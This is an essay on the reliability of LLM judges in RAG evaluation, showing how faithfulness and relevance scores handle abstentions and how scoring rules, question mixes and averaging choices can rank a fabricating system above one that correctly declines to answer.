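Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the items should get the same verdict. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), a study from another field, had people and two judge models label 130 short descriptions of what a model was trying to do. People accepted 122 and rejected 8. GPT-5 agreed with them on 122 (93.8%) but caught only one of the eight rejected descriptions, and its kappa was 0.18. A program that accepted everything would also have agreed on 122. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 125, only three more, but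 it caught six of the eight and had a kappa of 0.69.

Abstentions may be just as rare in a test of a RAG system. If 8 of 130 replies are abstentions, a judge could grade all 8 wrongly and still agree with people on 94% of replies.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on three general tests in which the judge picks the better of two replies. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38–0.51. The researchers attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. However, 85% agreement would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the remaining gap, because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them.

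Their other findings are more useful for choosing a judge. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one reply is objectively correct. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.31, while the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kappas of 0.61 and 0.88.

A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts, but it favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders. None of these tests measured faithfulness to a retrieved context or included reported results for abstentions.

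### Larger studies of RAG replies

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 replies, most of them from RAG systems. Three trained annotators and each judge compared every reply with a reference answer. Half of the judges agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.80), or better.

The best of these judges, Mixtral 8x22B, had a kappa of 0.81, but on JudgeBench it had the lowest kappa of all 21 judges, at 0.27. Comparing a reply with a reference answer is evidently a different skill from working out which of two replies is correct.

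This study probably did include abstentions. The prompt for replies with context instructed models to state when the documents lacked some of the required information, and one of the question sets, SQuAD 2.0, includes unanswerable questions. But Han and colleagues did not report agreement on abstentions separately. Their judges also had a reference answer, which could show that the information was missing.

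Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, studied something closer to faithfulness. For about 11,000 pairs of sentences and cited passages from 45 systems' replies, people and GPT-4o labelled whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support. When people worked independently, they chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. When they saw GPT-4o's label first, agreement rose to 72%, perhaps partly because the label influenced them.

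GPT-4o was more lenient than people working independently, who chose "no support" for 35% of pairs, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. But they ranked the systems similarly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

When a judge disagrees with a human label, the label is sometimes wrong. Another person reread 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the first annotator had disagreed, and chose GPT-4o's label about half the time and the annotator's about a third of the time. Some annotators had overlooked statements in the middle of a passage.

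The study automatically counted any sentence without a citation as "no support". Because an abstention usually has nothing to cite, it would get the lowest label without a person or GPT-4o reading it. The agreement figures come from sentences paired with passages, so they probably include few abstentions.

Small error rates can also add up over a long reply. *Averaging Bias* (2026) had an annotator label 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful or not. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the least accurate on up to 29%. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, a reply with ten supported claims has a 35% chance of a perfect score (0.9¹⁰).

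### Checks that included abstentions

*GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 144 small tests built for edge cases. Each has a question, some passages, a reply and the grades the reply should get. The reply is a correct abstention in 45 of the tests and a needless one in 18. Some of the abstentions also include related facts, as reply (e) does.

Using the researchers' own prompts, GPT-4 gave the expected verdict in 98.6% of tests of whether a reply had correctly declined to answer, compared with 83.3% for GPT-4o and 96.9% for people. A strong judge can therefore grade abstentions about as well as people can. However, the prompts included a reference answer and defined separate verdicts for correct and needless abstentions, both of which the usual reference-free scores lack.

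Muller and colleagues also tested Ragas and DeepEval with GPT-4 as the judge. A score passed if it was within 0.2 of the average human estimate. Both tools failed many of the tests. In one case, Ragas gave a faithfulness score of 0.75 to a reply that people considered fully faithful. Es and colleagues had found good agreement with people, but on easier comparisons.

A judge's general agreement with GPT-4 did not reliably predict how well it handled these edge cases. Prometheus 2 is a version of Mixtral trained for grading. Its completeness scores correlated more strongly with GPT-4's than Mixtral's did (0.62 against 0.43), but it passed only 25% of the completeness tests, while Mixtral passed 61%.

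A judge also has to recognize an abstention before it can grade one. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* checked this on 100 replies to unanswerable questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with one human annotator on 84. In ten of the 16 disagreements, the judge labeled the reply an abstention and the annotator did not. The paper calls this a conservative bias, but a split of ten to six could easily be chance. A 16% disagreement rate could matter if two systems' abstention rates differ by only a few points.

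Some judges seem to prefer an answer to an abstention. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,000 difficult pairs of replies in which the better one depends on the context. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, chose the better reply in both orders of presentation in only about 55% of cases. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) ran the same test on other judges, mostly open-weight models and models trained to score replies, and found that they often preferred an attempted answer even when the context was insufficient. A judge with that preference might choose the invented research budget in (b) over the correct abstention in (a).

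Mohammadi's study of partly covered questions, described earlier, also included abstentions. He labelled ten replies in each of three rounds without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each reply had three parts, which gave 30 verdicts per round:

| Round | Judge | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no verdict for added claims | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2: verdict for added claims introduced | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
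| 3: clearer rules, new replies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| 3: clearer rules, same new replies | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

The new verdict applied when the model answered a part correctly but added an unsupported claim. Of the 12 disagreements in round 2, Mohammadi attributed five to his own mistakes and three to the judge, and considered four borderline. Each round used different replies, so the new verdict may not explain the whole drop.

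Mohammadi's findings are fairly encouraging for grading abstentions. He reports that he and the judge could both easily tell whether a part had been answered, and that the difficulty was deciding whether an answer went slightly beyond the material. But his judge was explicitly told to accept abstentions on uncovered parts, and the sample was small. The kappa of 0.89 under his first set of rules doesn't carry over to his second set, let alone to another tool's prompt.

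### Changing the judge or its instructions

Mohammadi had both judges grade all the replies that the two tested models wrote without the instruction to answer only from the material. The figures are the share of parts that each model handled correctly, by answering from the material alone or by making no claim about a part it didn't cover:

| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5's replies | Llama 3.1 8B's replies | Difference |
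|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |

Claude Haiku looks clearly better when the first judge scores the replies, but the models are indistinguishable when the stronger judge scores the same replies. The first result was fragile, since its 95% interval ran from +0.01 to +0.19, but a developer who had used only that judge might have chosen a system because of it.

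Claude Haiku may have favoured its own replies. It found added claims in 25% of the covered parts of its own replies, and Sonnet found them in 56%. For Llama's replies, the figures were 26% and 41%. The wider gap for Haiku's replies fits self-preference, but Haiku was also more lenient than Sonnet towards Llama's. Mohammadi couldn't separate self-preference from the effect of differences in how Haiku and Llama write.

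Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings to separate the two explanations. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded all the replies, and three people rated each reply. The researchers estimated whether a judge scored its own replies higher than other models' replies that people had rated equally well. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and both also favoured models from their own families. Llama 3 8B scored its own replies lower.

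The bias was small, but a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about the same size. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the systems it grades, or several judges from different families. The study did not report results for abstentions, so it is unclear whether judges also favour their own way of declining to answer.

Judges from different model families can still disagree a lot. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* had Claude Opus 4.7 grade the faithfulness of 220 replies that Ragas had scored with GPT-5.1. The two judges placed 78.2% of the replies on the same side of 0.5, with a kappa of 0.35. The study therefore reports rankings and differences between systems rather than absolute scores. Mohammadi's result suggests that close rankings can change too.

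Combining judges may improve agreement with people. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ten judges with human ratings of how well RAG replies were grounded. The best single judge had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings, a simple average of all ten had 0.58, and a system that chose the judges likely to be most reliable for each reply had 0.68. The best single judge varied by task, and the judges that the researchers examined closely did worse on longer replies.

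Developers can also tune a prompt too closely to the examples they use to check it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) refined a faithfulness prompt on 540 labelled examples, then tested it on 108 new ones. Agreement with the labels, measured by kappa, stayed at 0.71 when Kimi was the judge but fell from 0.56 to 0.35 for DeepSeek, the model used to refine the prompt.

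Giving a judge a reference text can make it less accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checked 310 summaries against their source articles with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad items) of 0.77. When the judge was also given a human-written summary of the same article, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.62 because it began to reject correct sentences. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite for maths, where a reference solution helped.

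A judge may also refuse to give a verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. An agreement figure that leaves out the declined items covers only the items the judge graded.

### What agreement figures justify for unanswerable questions

High agreement with people is a good reason to trust a judge on replies like those in the test, as long as its instructions stay the same. That agreement may not hold for a system that abstains more often. Suppose a judge grades every answer as people would but gets every abstention wrong. It would agree with people 95% of the time in a test where 5% of replies are abstentions, but only 70% of the time in real use if 30% are.

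Developers should therefore measure agreement separately for answers, correct abstentions and needless abstentions, with enough examples of each. If a judge grades ten out of ten abstentions correctly, its true error rate on abstentions could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). If it grades fifty out of fifty correctly, that limit falls to about 6%.

Agreement between the judge and people also doesn't show that the scoring rule is good. People who followed the TruLens instructions for answer relevance would give reply (a) a 0, as the judge should, so they would agree perfectly. But many of the same people would presumably rather receive (a) than the invented figure in (b).

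## What happens when two systems are compared on these scores

Even if a judge follows its instructions perfectly, the rule for scoring abstentions can determine which of two systems looks better. Suppose a developer tests two systems on 100 questions, and the context contains the answers to 70 of them but not to the other 30.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 60 |
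| Fabrications | 30 | 0 |
| Needless abstentions | 0 | 10 |
| Correct abstentions | 0 | 30 |

System A answers every question, getting all 70 answerable ones right and making up answers to the other 30. System B abstains on those 30 and on 10 of the answerable questions, and gets the remaining 60 right. If a correct abstention counts as the right response, A handles 70 questions properly and B handles 90. A's users get ten more correct answers than B's, but they also get 30 invented answers that look just like the correct ones.

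To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each reply makes one claim, that the context neither supports nor contradicts A's fabrications, and that the judge cannot tell they are false. Both systems receive the same passages, so their retrieval relevance is identical.

### The same replies under different rules

| Score | How abstentions count | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, support rule | as unsupported claims | 0.70 | 0.60 |
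| Faithfulness, support rule | full marks, or left out | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness, contradiction rule | needless ones contradict the context | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Faithfulness, contradiction rule | none contradicts the context | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer relevance | zero | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Answer relevance | as addressing the question | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B leads in only one of the six rows. A leads in three, and the other two are ties.

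The first row is realistic, since Mohammadi found that Ragas counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported. B then loses a point for each of its 40 abstentions and A loses one for each of its 30 fabrications, so the score ranks A higher even though B doesn't invent answers. In the second row, B's 40 abstentions either count as perfectly faithful or are left out of the calculation, and B leads by 0.30.

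Under the contradiction rule, A gets full marks for the same reason that eyanpen's 20 unsupported claims did. eyanpen recommends turning on the setting that penalizes such claims, which would lower A's score to 0.70 because of its fabrications. But if the judge can't confirm B's correct abstentions either, B's score would fall to 0.60, which is still below A's.

A faithfulness judge that checked each abstention against the context would score A at 0.70 and B at 0.90, the share of questions each system handled properly. None of the tools' standard rules is certain to produce these scores.

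The rules alone cause these differences. Using a different judge can also change the scores, although *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* found that its four main configurations ranked in the same order when a second judge graded faithfulness.

### Averaging faithfulness and answer relevance

Under the TruLens and Langfuse rules, A scores 0.70 for faithfulness and 1.00 for relevance, and B scores 1.00 and 0.60. A developer who wants a single number might average them. Each kind of reply then contributes the following:

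| Reply | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fabrication | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct abstention | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Needless abstention | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Let u be the share of questions that are unanswerable and n the share on which B abstains needlessly. A loses half a point on each unanswerable question, and B loses half a point on each abstention:

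A = 1 − u/2

B = 1 − (u + n)/2

With u = 0.3 and n = 0.1, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.80. The gap is always n/2, whatever the share of unanswerable questions. The two would tie if B never abstained needlessly, but a single needless abstention puts A ahead.

The average is therefore the same whether a system fabricates or correctly abstains. If A abstained on all 30 unanswerable questions, its faithfulness would rise from 0.70 to 1.00, its relevance would fall from 1.00 to 0.70, and its average would stay at 0.85. A system that invented every answer and one that declined every question would both average 0.5.

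Other ways of combining the scores don't help much. The harmonic mean of the two totals is 0.82 for A and 0.75 for B. Counting only the replies that pass both checks gives A 0.70 and B 0.60, because a fabrication fails one check and so does an abstention.

Giving faithfulness more weight can reverse the order. If faithfulness has weight w and relevance has the rest, then

A = 1 − w × u

B = 1 − (1 − w) × (u + n)

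and B leads when w is greater than (u + n)/(2u + n). In this example the threshold is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give A 0.82 and B 0.84. So a developer could choose the winner by choosing the weight, and the heavier weight would also make needless abstentions cheaper, since each would now cost only 0.4 instead of 0.5.

Adding retrieval relevance to the average makes the two systems look more alike, because both get the same score for it.

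### A biomedical study with and without documents

Bal and Puhan (2026) used an average of this kind in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which compared five ways of retrieving text from about 40,000 medical research passages. They ranked the methods by the unweighted mean of four DeepEval scores on 250 questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions written by experts. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded the replies. For comparison, Bal and Puhan also ran the system with no retrieved passages.

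| Score | No context | Five retrieval methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.978 | 0.893–0.902 |
| Answer relevance | 0.287 | 0.658–0.701 |
| Contextual precision | 0 | 0.671–0.852 |
| Contextual recall | 0 | 0.775–0.887 |
| Mean of the four | 0.316 | 0.772–0.827 |

The system without documents got the best faithfulness score of the six. Bal and Puhan rightly call this an artefact of DeepEval's contradiction rule, since a claim can't contradict a missing context. A judge that made no mistakes would have given exactly 1. For this reason, they warn against interpreting faithfulness alone. The two zeros also follow from the set-up, so half of the no-context system's overall mean was fixed before it answered any questions.

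The paper's explanation of the low relevance score is less certain. It attributes the score to GPT-4o-mini not knowing enough about medicine to answer such questions by itself, and describes the model's replies as "generically biomedical". But the prompt told the model to answer only from the retrieved documents, and to write "Insufficient evidence in provided sources." if they weren't sufficient. A model that followed this instruction without any documents would have abstained on every question, including those it could have answered from memory.

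The paper calls the system prompt "fixed" and describes the no-context condition as the same pipeline without retrieved passages, so the instruction probably applied in that condition. But Bal and Puhan don't report how many replies were abstentions, so this is only a possibility.

The mean of 0.287 is compatible with frequent abstention. If abstentions scored 0 and all other replies averaged 0.70, as they did with the best retrieval method, abstentions on 59% of the questions would produce that mean. The share could be much higher if some abstentions scored above 0. The prompt required the disclaimer "Not medical advice. Consult healthcare professionals." An abstention with this disclaimer might contain three statements, and if the judge counted only the first as relevant, the reply would score 0.33. Abstentions scoring 0 or 0.33 could therefore average 0.287 without any other replies.

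The disclaimer may also have affected the other results. A reply with five relevant statements and two sentences of disclaimer would score 5/7, or 0.71, even if it answered the question perfectly. The retrieval methods scored close to that.

*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on the idea that a model without documents writes irrelevant replies. It tested systems on 300 questions about AI policy, using the Ragas approach. A small model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.733 for relevance without retrieval and 0.746 with it, whereas the lack of documents cut the score by more than half in the biomedical study. The comparison is loose because the studies differed in subject, model and scoring tool. A prompt that demanded abstention would explain the gap in results.

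If abstentions do account for most of the drop, the biomedical result mainly shows that the model followed its instructions, and it is weak evidence about what the model knows or how much retrieval adds to that knowledge. Bal and Puhan state that their raw outputs are public, so counting the replies that contain "Insufficient evidence" should show whether abstentions account for most of the drop. A second run with a prompt that allowed the model to answer from memory would be a fairer test of its knowledge.

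Abstentions may also have affected the ranking of the retrieval methods. Maximal marginal relevance, which picks passages that differ from one another, had the lowest relevance score (0.658). It also had the lowest contextual recall (0.775), so it missed part of the evidence more often. Bal and Puhan suggest that the varied passages drew the replies away from the question. The model may equally have abstained more often because it had less evidence, but the scores don't show which happened.

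### A database search compared with a web search

When the systems draw on different kinds of sources, one may report missing data much more often than the other. *Tursio Database Search* (Jain, 2026) compared a product that answers questions from a company's database with ChatGPT and Perplexity, which answered from general knowledge and the web. Jain was a consultant to Tursio, which makes the product, and the co-authors work there.

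The questions were the kind credit union staff might ask about accounts and loans. DeepEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, scored each reply for answer relevance, and a reply passed if it scored at least 0.5.

| Difficulty | Tursio | Perplexity | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 44 of 45 | 58 of 60 | 51 of 52 |
| Medium | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 | 38 of 38 |

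One question was which behaviours predict that a borrower 30 days behind on payments will fall 90 days behind. The database lacked the necessary data, and Tursio replied that "no data points were found". The paper calls this the correct behaviour, yet the reply scored 0.0. DeepEval has no stated rule for abstentions, so another judge might have rated the reply relevant, particularly if the reply had named the missing data instead of suggesting that the user change the filters.

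Tursio failed six medium and hard questions on answer relevance. The paper attributes most of its failures at those levels to missing data, so at least four of the six were presumably abstentions. Across all three difficulty levels, Tursio passed 96 of 103 questions (93.2%) and Perplexity passed 114 of 118 (96.6%). Counting four abstentions as passes would raise Tursio to 100 of 103 (97.1%), and excluding them would give 96 of 99 (97.0%). Either rule would put Tursio slightly ahead of Perplexity, though these differences are far too small to show which product is better.

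Abstentions also lowered the study's scores for completeness, helpfulness and focus. Only 45% of Tursio's replies to medium questions passed the completeness test, and many scored near zero where the database lacked data. A single missing database column can therefore lower several scores at once, which can look like several independent weaknesses in a table of results.

No score in the study measured whether an answer was true or supported by a source, so a system would probably have scored higher by inventing a figure than by admitting that it had none. The web systems also had an easier set of questions. Because those systems had no access to the database, the researchers rewrote each question to be answerable from public information and discarded the ones they couldn't match. Tursio received the original questions, some of which asked for data that its database didn't contain. In the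 100-question example, this means u was close to zero for ChatGPT and Perplexity but not for Tursio.

Jain concludes that the three products' relevance is statistically comparable because none of the differences was significant. With 20 to 60 questions per group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they are equal. And since the products answered different questions, even a significant difference would have been hard to attribute to the products.

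Two systems with similarly high relevance scores can also differ greatly in accuracy. In Mathur and colleagues' AI policy study, GPT-5.4 without web search scored 0.744 for relevance, and a retrieval system built on Mistral scored 0.746. For accuracy, GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 and the retrieval system only 0.605. When questions concerned recent policies missing from the collection, the retriever supplied related but outdated documents. The model sometimes based confident wrong answers on them, a milder form of the failure seen in System A.

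### Questions that only one system can answer

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) compared three systems on the same 20 questions about filings by US companies, asking each question three times. One system wrote database queries, one searched passages by similarity of meaning, and one used a knowledge graph, a network of links between people, companies and documents, to decide which filings to read. A fixed program scored the replies by checking for required names, wrong names, keywords and citations. Amin avoided an LLM judge because its own hallucinations could be mistaken for those of the systems.

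| Result (of 60 attempts) | Database queries | Passage search | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 36 | 9 | 50 |
| Correct but without a valid citation | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Refused | 8 | 39 | 1 |
| Falsehood | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other failure | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The passage search ranks last if only passes count, but ties for first if the aim is to avoid recorded falsehoods. Neither ranking is wrong, and the separate counts show why they differ. A relevance judge that gave 0 to each refusal and 1 to everything else would have scored the systems 0.87, 0.35 and 0.98, counting the six falsehoods the same as correct answers.

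The labels also miss some false statements. The program found refusals by searching for phrases such as "insufficient" or "unable to", and it didn't check them for falsehoods. A reply that named the wrong company and then mentioned missing data would count as a refusal. The graph system also gave wrong answers that the program didn't label as falsehoods. For example, it correctly named Delaware as the most common place of incorporation for subsidiaries but gave the number as 2,415 instead of 62,504, and the program labeled this "other failure".

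Most of the passage search's refusals were probably reasonable given the text it had. When Amin asked about supply-chain risks at the drug company Moderna, the system retrieved passages about supply-chain risks at other companies. Five of the 20 questions were about companies connected to a particular person, but the passage index held only the sections on business risks. None of those sections contained the surnames of the people in the hardest questions. The other two systems could look up who held which post.

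The same question can therefore be answerable for one system and unanswerable for another. In the 100-question example, A and B received the same context, so u was the same for both. When the systems retrieve different material, a developer has to decide whether "answerable" means answerable from each system's own context or from all the data available to any of the systems. Under the first definition, most of the passage search's refusals count as correct abstentions, and the score mainly tests the model that writes the replies. Under the second, many of them count as failures, and the score tests the whole system, including the choice of what to index. A buyer who wants answers probably cares more about the second score, and a developer deciding which part to repair needs both.

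*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) describes a related problem with fixed labels. In TyDi QA, a multilingual question set, retrieval had missed the relevant text for 50–74% of the questions that annotators had marked unanswerable. If a better retriever finds that text, the label is out of date. Suppose a test marks 30 questions as unanswerable, but a new system finds the answers to ten of them and replies correctly. A scorer that relies on the labels would record ten fabrications, and the new system could rank below an older one that found nothing and abstained.

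Amin's study also shows how a change that makes a system answer more often can look like an improvement. Adding a fuller description of the database led the query-writing system to attempt questions it had previously refused. Some of the new answers mixed up people with the same surname. For example, a question about Monica Lozano returned companies connected with Mariano and Santiago Lozano. A relevance score that gives zero to abstentions would have risen with each of those mistakes.

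The outcome could also vary between attempts. On four of the five questions about people, the query-writing system produced a falsehood at least once and some other result at least once. A comparison with only one attempt per question might have recorded a refusal instead of the falsehood.

### How the mix of questions changes the ranking

Test designers usually choose the proportion of unanswerable questions, and their choice can favour one kind of system. Suppose that, as before, A answers every question, while B abstains on all the unanswerable questions and one in seven of the answerable ones. The table shows how their results change with u, the share of questions that are unanswerable. "Handled properly" is the share of questions that a system answers correctly or correctly declines. The average is the one derived above, with full faithfulness and zero relevance for abstentions.

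| u | Handled properly: A | Handled properly: B | Average: A | Average: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

B handles a larger share of questions properly than A once more than 12.5% of them are unanswerable, but its average score never overtakes A's. B's average even falls as the proportion of unanswerable questions rises, because it loses half a point for every correct abstention, even though these questions suit its cautious behaviour.

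*Why RAGs Hallucinate* shows how much this can matter for real products. It tested three commercial RAG systems on 1,000 questions, three times each, with one document per question in the collection. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer, and the researchers kept these to test whether the systems would abstain. Gemini's system had the highest ordinary accuracy at 96.8%, followed by OpenAI's at 94.8% and CustomGPT.ai's at 86.6%. But Gemini's attempted an answer in 53 of the 54 trials with those 18 questions. It was right in 33 of those trials, presumably from memory, and its accuracy figure includes them.

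The last column uses the published counts to estimate how each system would perform if 30% of the questions were unanswerable. It assumes that this change in the mix of questions would not change how each system behaves.

| System | Correct when answerable | Abstained when unanswerable | Handled properly at 1.8% unanswerable | Handled properly at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96% | 78% | 96% | 91% |
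| Gemini | 97% | 2% | 96% | 69% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 88% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

CustomGPT.ai's system would overtake Gemini's if about 10% of the questions were unanswerable. This estimate is rough because the abstention rates come from only 18 questions, which weren't chosen to represent what users ask. The researchers disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai. Their prompt told only the other two products to decline when the information was missing, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the products from that of the instructions. Still, reporting the unanswerable questions separately showed that one system almost never abstained, which the overall scores could hardly have shown when only 1.8% of the questions were unanswerable.

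Some comparisons leave out the unanswerable questions. LoCoMo tests how well AI systems remember long conversations. According to *LoCoMo*, a page by its competitor Hebb Mind, the company Mem0 follows the usual practice for this test of leaving out 446 questions that the model should refuse, partly because some of the reference answers have known problems. That leaves about 1,540 questions. In the 100-question example, removing the unanswerable questions would give A 70 out of 70 and B 60 out of 70, because it would remove all of A's fabrications and all of B's correct abstentions.

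A dispute between two vendors, Zep and Mem0, is also partly about how to handle those questions. Atlan's *zep vs mem0* reports that Zep, which uses a knowledge graph, claimed a score of 84% on LoCoMo. Mem0 recalculated it as 58.44%, alleging errors in how Zep had included the questions that should be refused. Zep now gives its score as 75.14% and blames a faulty set-up for the 65.99% reported in a Mem0 paper. Both companies have an interest in the result, and their remaining disagreement is about more than the choice of questions. But readers can't tell from the percentages alone which questions each one covers.

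One way to avoid the problem is to report answerable and unanswerable questions separately. *DeclineCraft* has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, the same proportions as in the example, and reports a rate for each group. Changing the proportions would not change the expected rates. Letting models request more rounds of retrieval raised their average accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%, but it significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in 30 of 40 configurations, a drop that an accuracy score would not have shown.

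### What happens when missing scores are left out

A tool that gives no faithfulness score to an abstention leaves the developer to decide how to combine the scores that remain. Suppose B's 40 abstentions have no faithfulness score and get zero for relevance. Four ordinary ways of calculating an overall average give different results:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average each score over the replies that have one, then average the two results | 0.85 | 0.80 |
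| Average whatever scores each reply has, then average the replies | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Leave out every reply with a missing score | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Leave out every question on which either system has a missing score | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two methods look almost the same in a spreadsheet, since one averages the columns first and the other the rows. The second method counts an abstention as zero overall, because its only score is a zero for relevance. The third method leaves out B's abstentions, so the developer could report a perfect score for B without mentioning that the score covers only 60 of the 100 questions.

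Comparing the systems only on questions that have scores for both makes the result more misleading here, although it is normally a good precaution. B abstained on every question for which A invented an answer, so removing the questions where B has no score also removes all of A's fabrications and makes the two systems look equally perfect.

Leaving out abstentions can also inflate the score of a system that declines difficult questions. Suppose 50 questions are easy and 20 are hard, and both systems would average 0.95 for faithfulness on the easy questions and 0.70 on the hard ones. A system that answers all 70 scores 0.88, while one that abstains on the hard questions scores 0.95. Comparing only the 50 questions that both answered would correctly show a tie, but it would leave out the 20 others that the first system answered.

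Some missing scores come from unfinished answers rather than abstentions. *DeclineCraft* found that 1.9% of answers reached the length limit before the model gave a final reply. It left these out of its rates for abstaining and attempting an answer, but counted them as zero for accuracy. Both choices are defensible, and the paper states them openly. But if one model produced most of the unfinished answers, its accuracy would fall while its abstention rate would not.

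In the database comparison, Jain attributes the unequal numbers of simple questions (45 for Tursio, 60 for Perplexity and 52 for ChatGPT) to occasional timeouts. The web systems were also instructed to return an empty answer if public information wasn't enough, but Jain doesn't report how many empty answers there were or how they were scored. If Jain left them out, abstaining would not have lowered the web systems' scores, while Tursio's "no data points were found" scored zero.

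## When declining to answer deserves credit

Reply (a), "The report does not state research spending", is true and tells the user to look elsewhere, but it doesn't give the figure they asked for. Developers weigh those two facts differently. Some give the reply no credit for relevance and count it separately, some give it full marks for faithfulness, and some give it credit only if the information really was missing.

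### No credit for relevance, but a separate count

Langfuse marks refusals as failing on relevance because they don't address the question, and because passing them would hide it when a model starts declining more often. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 85 of them relevantly. After an update it declines 40 questions, including 10 of the 15 it previously answered off topic. It now gives only 55 relevant answers, but if refusals pass, its relevance score rises from 0.85 to 0.95. Under Langfuse's rule, the score falls to 0.55 and the separate refusal rate rises from 0 to 0.40, so the developer can see the change.

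The objection is that the separate count is easily lost when someone summarizes the results. Langfuse's sample code records both scores for every reply, but the only summary figure it calculates for a test run is the average relevance. For the two systems compared earlier, that average would be 1.00 for A, which invents answers to 30 questions, and 0.60 for B, which invents none.

The refusal scores are still in Langfuse, and a few more lines of code would average them too. That average would give B a refusal rate of 0.40, which doesn't show that 30 of its 40 abstentions were correct. A developer who wants to rank the systems would still have to decide how much a refusal should count against B.

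### Full marks for faithfulness

The case for giving "I don't know" full marks is that a reply can be unfaithful only through what it asserts, and an admission of ignorance asserts nothing about the subject. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used this reasoning in *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" and "I don't know" qualified even if the model in some sense knew the answer. *TruthfulQA* measures truth about the world rather than agreement with a context, but the TruLens prompt that Snowflake published also gives abstentions the maximum groundedness score.

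Lin and colleagues noted that a model that answered "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so they also scored informativeness, meaning whether an answer reduces the uncertainty that the question raises. The best version of GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The person who took the same test scored 94% and 87%. Changing GPT-3's prompt significantly affected how often its answers were truthful, but not how often they were both truthful and informative, so the better prompts seem mainly to have replaced false answers with uninformative ones.

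TruLens has a similar safeguard because its answer relevance score gives refusals zero, but the safeguard works only if people read the two scores side by side instead of averaging them.

The argument also doesn't support full marks for every reply that declines to answer. It supports them for a bare admission of ignorance such as "I don't know", which makes no claim about the report. But reply (d), "The report does not state revenue", makes a false claim about the report, so it isn't truthful under Lin and colleagues' definition.

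### Credit only when the information was missing

Someone who asks a RAG system about a contract wants either the answer from the contract or an accurate statement that it isn't there. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* calls this the implicit promise of such products and treats declining as correct when the collection lacks the answer. On this view, (a) deserves credit because it keeps that promise, but (d) doesn't, because the page gave the revenue.

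To credit an abstention, someone has to know whether the answer was missing, and labels can be wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) calls clean labels a prerequisite for scoring abstentions, because a model that rightly abstains on a flawed question loses points for the labeller's mistake.

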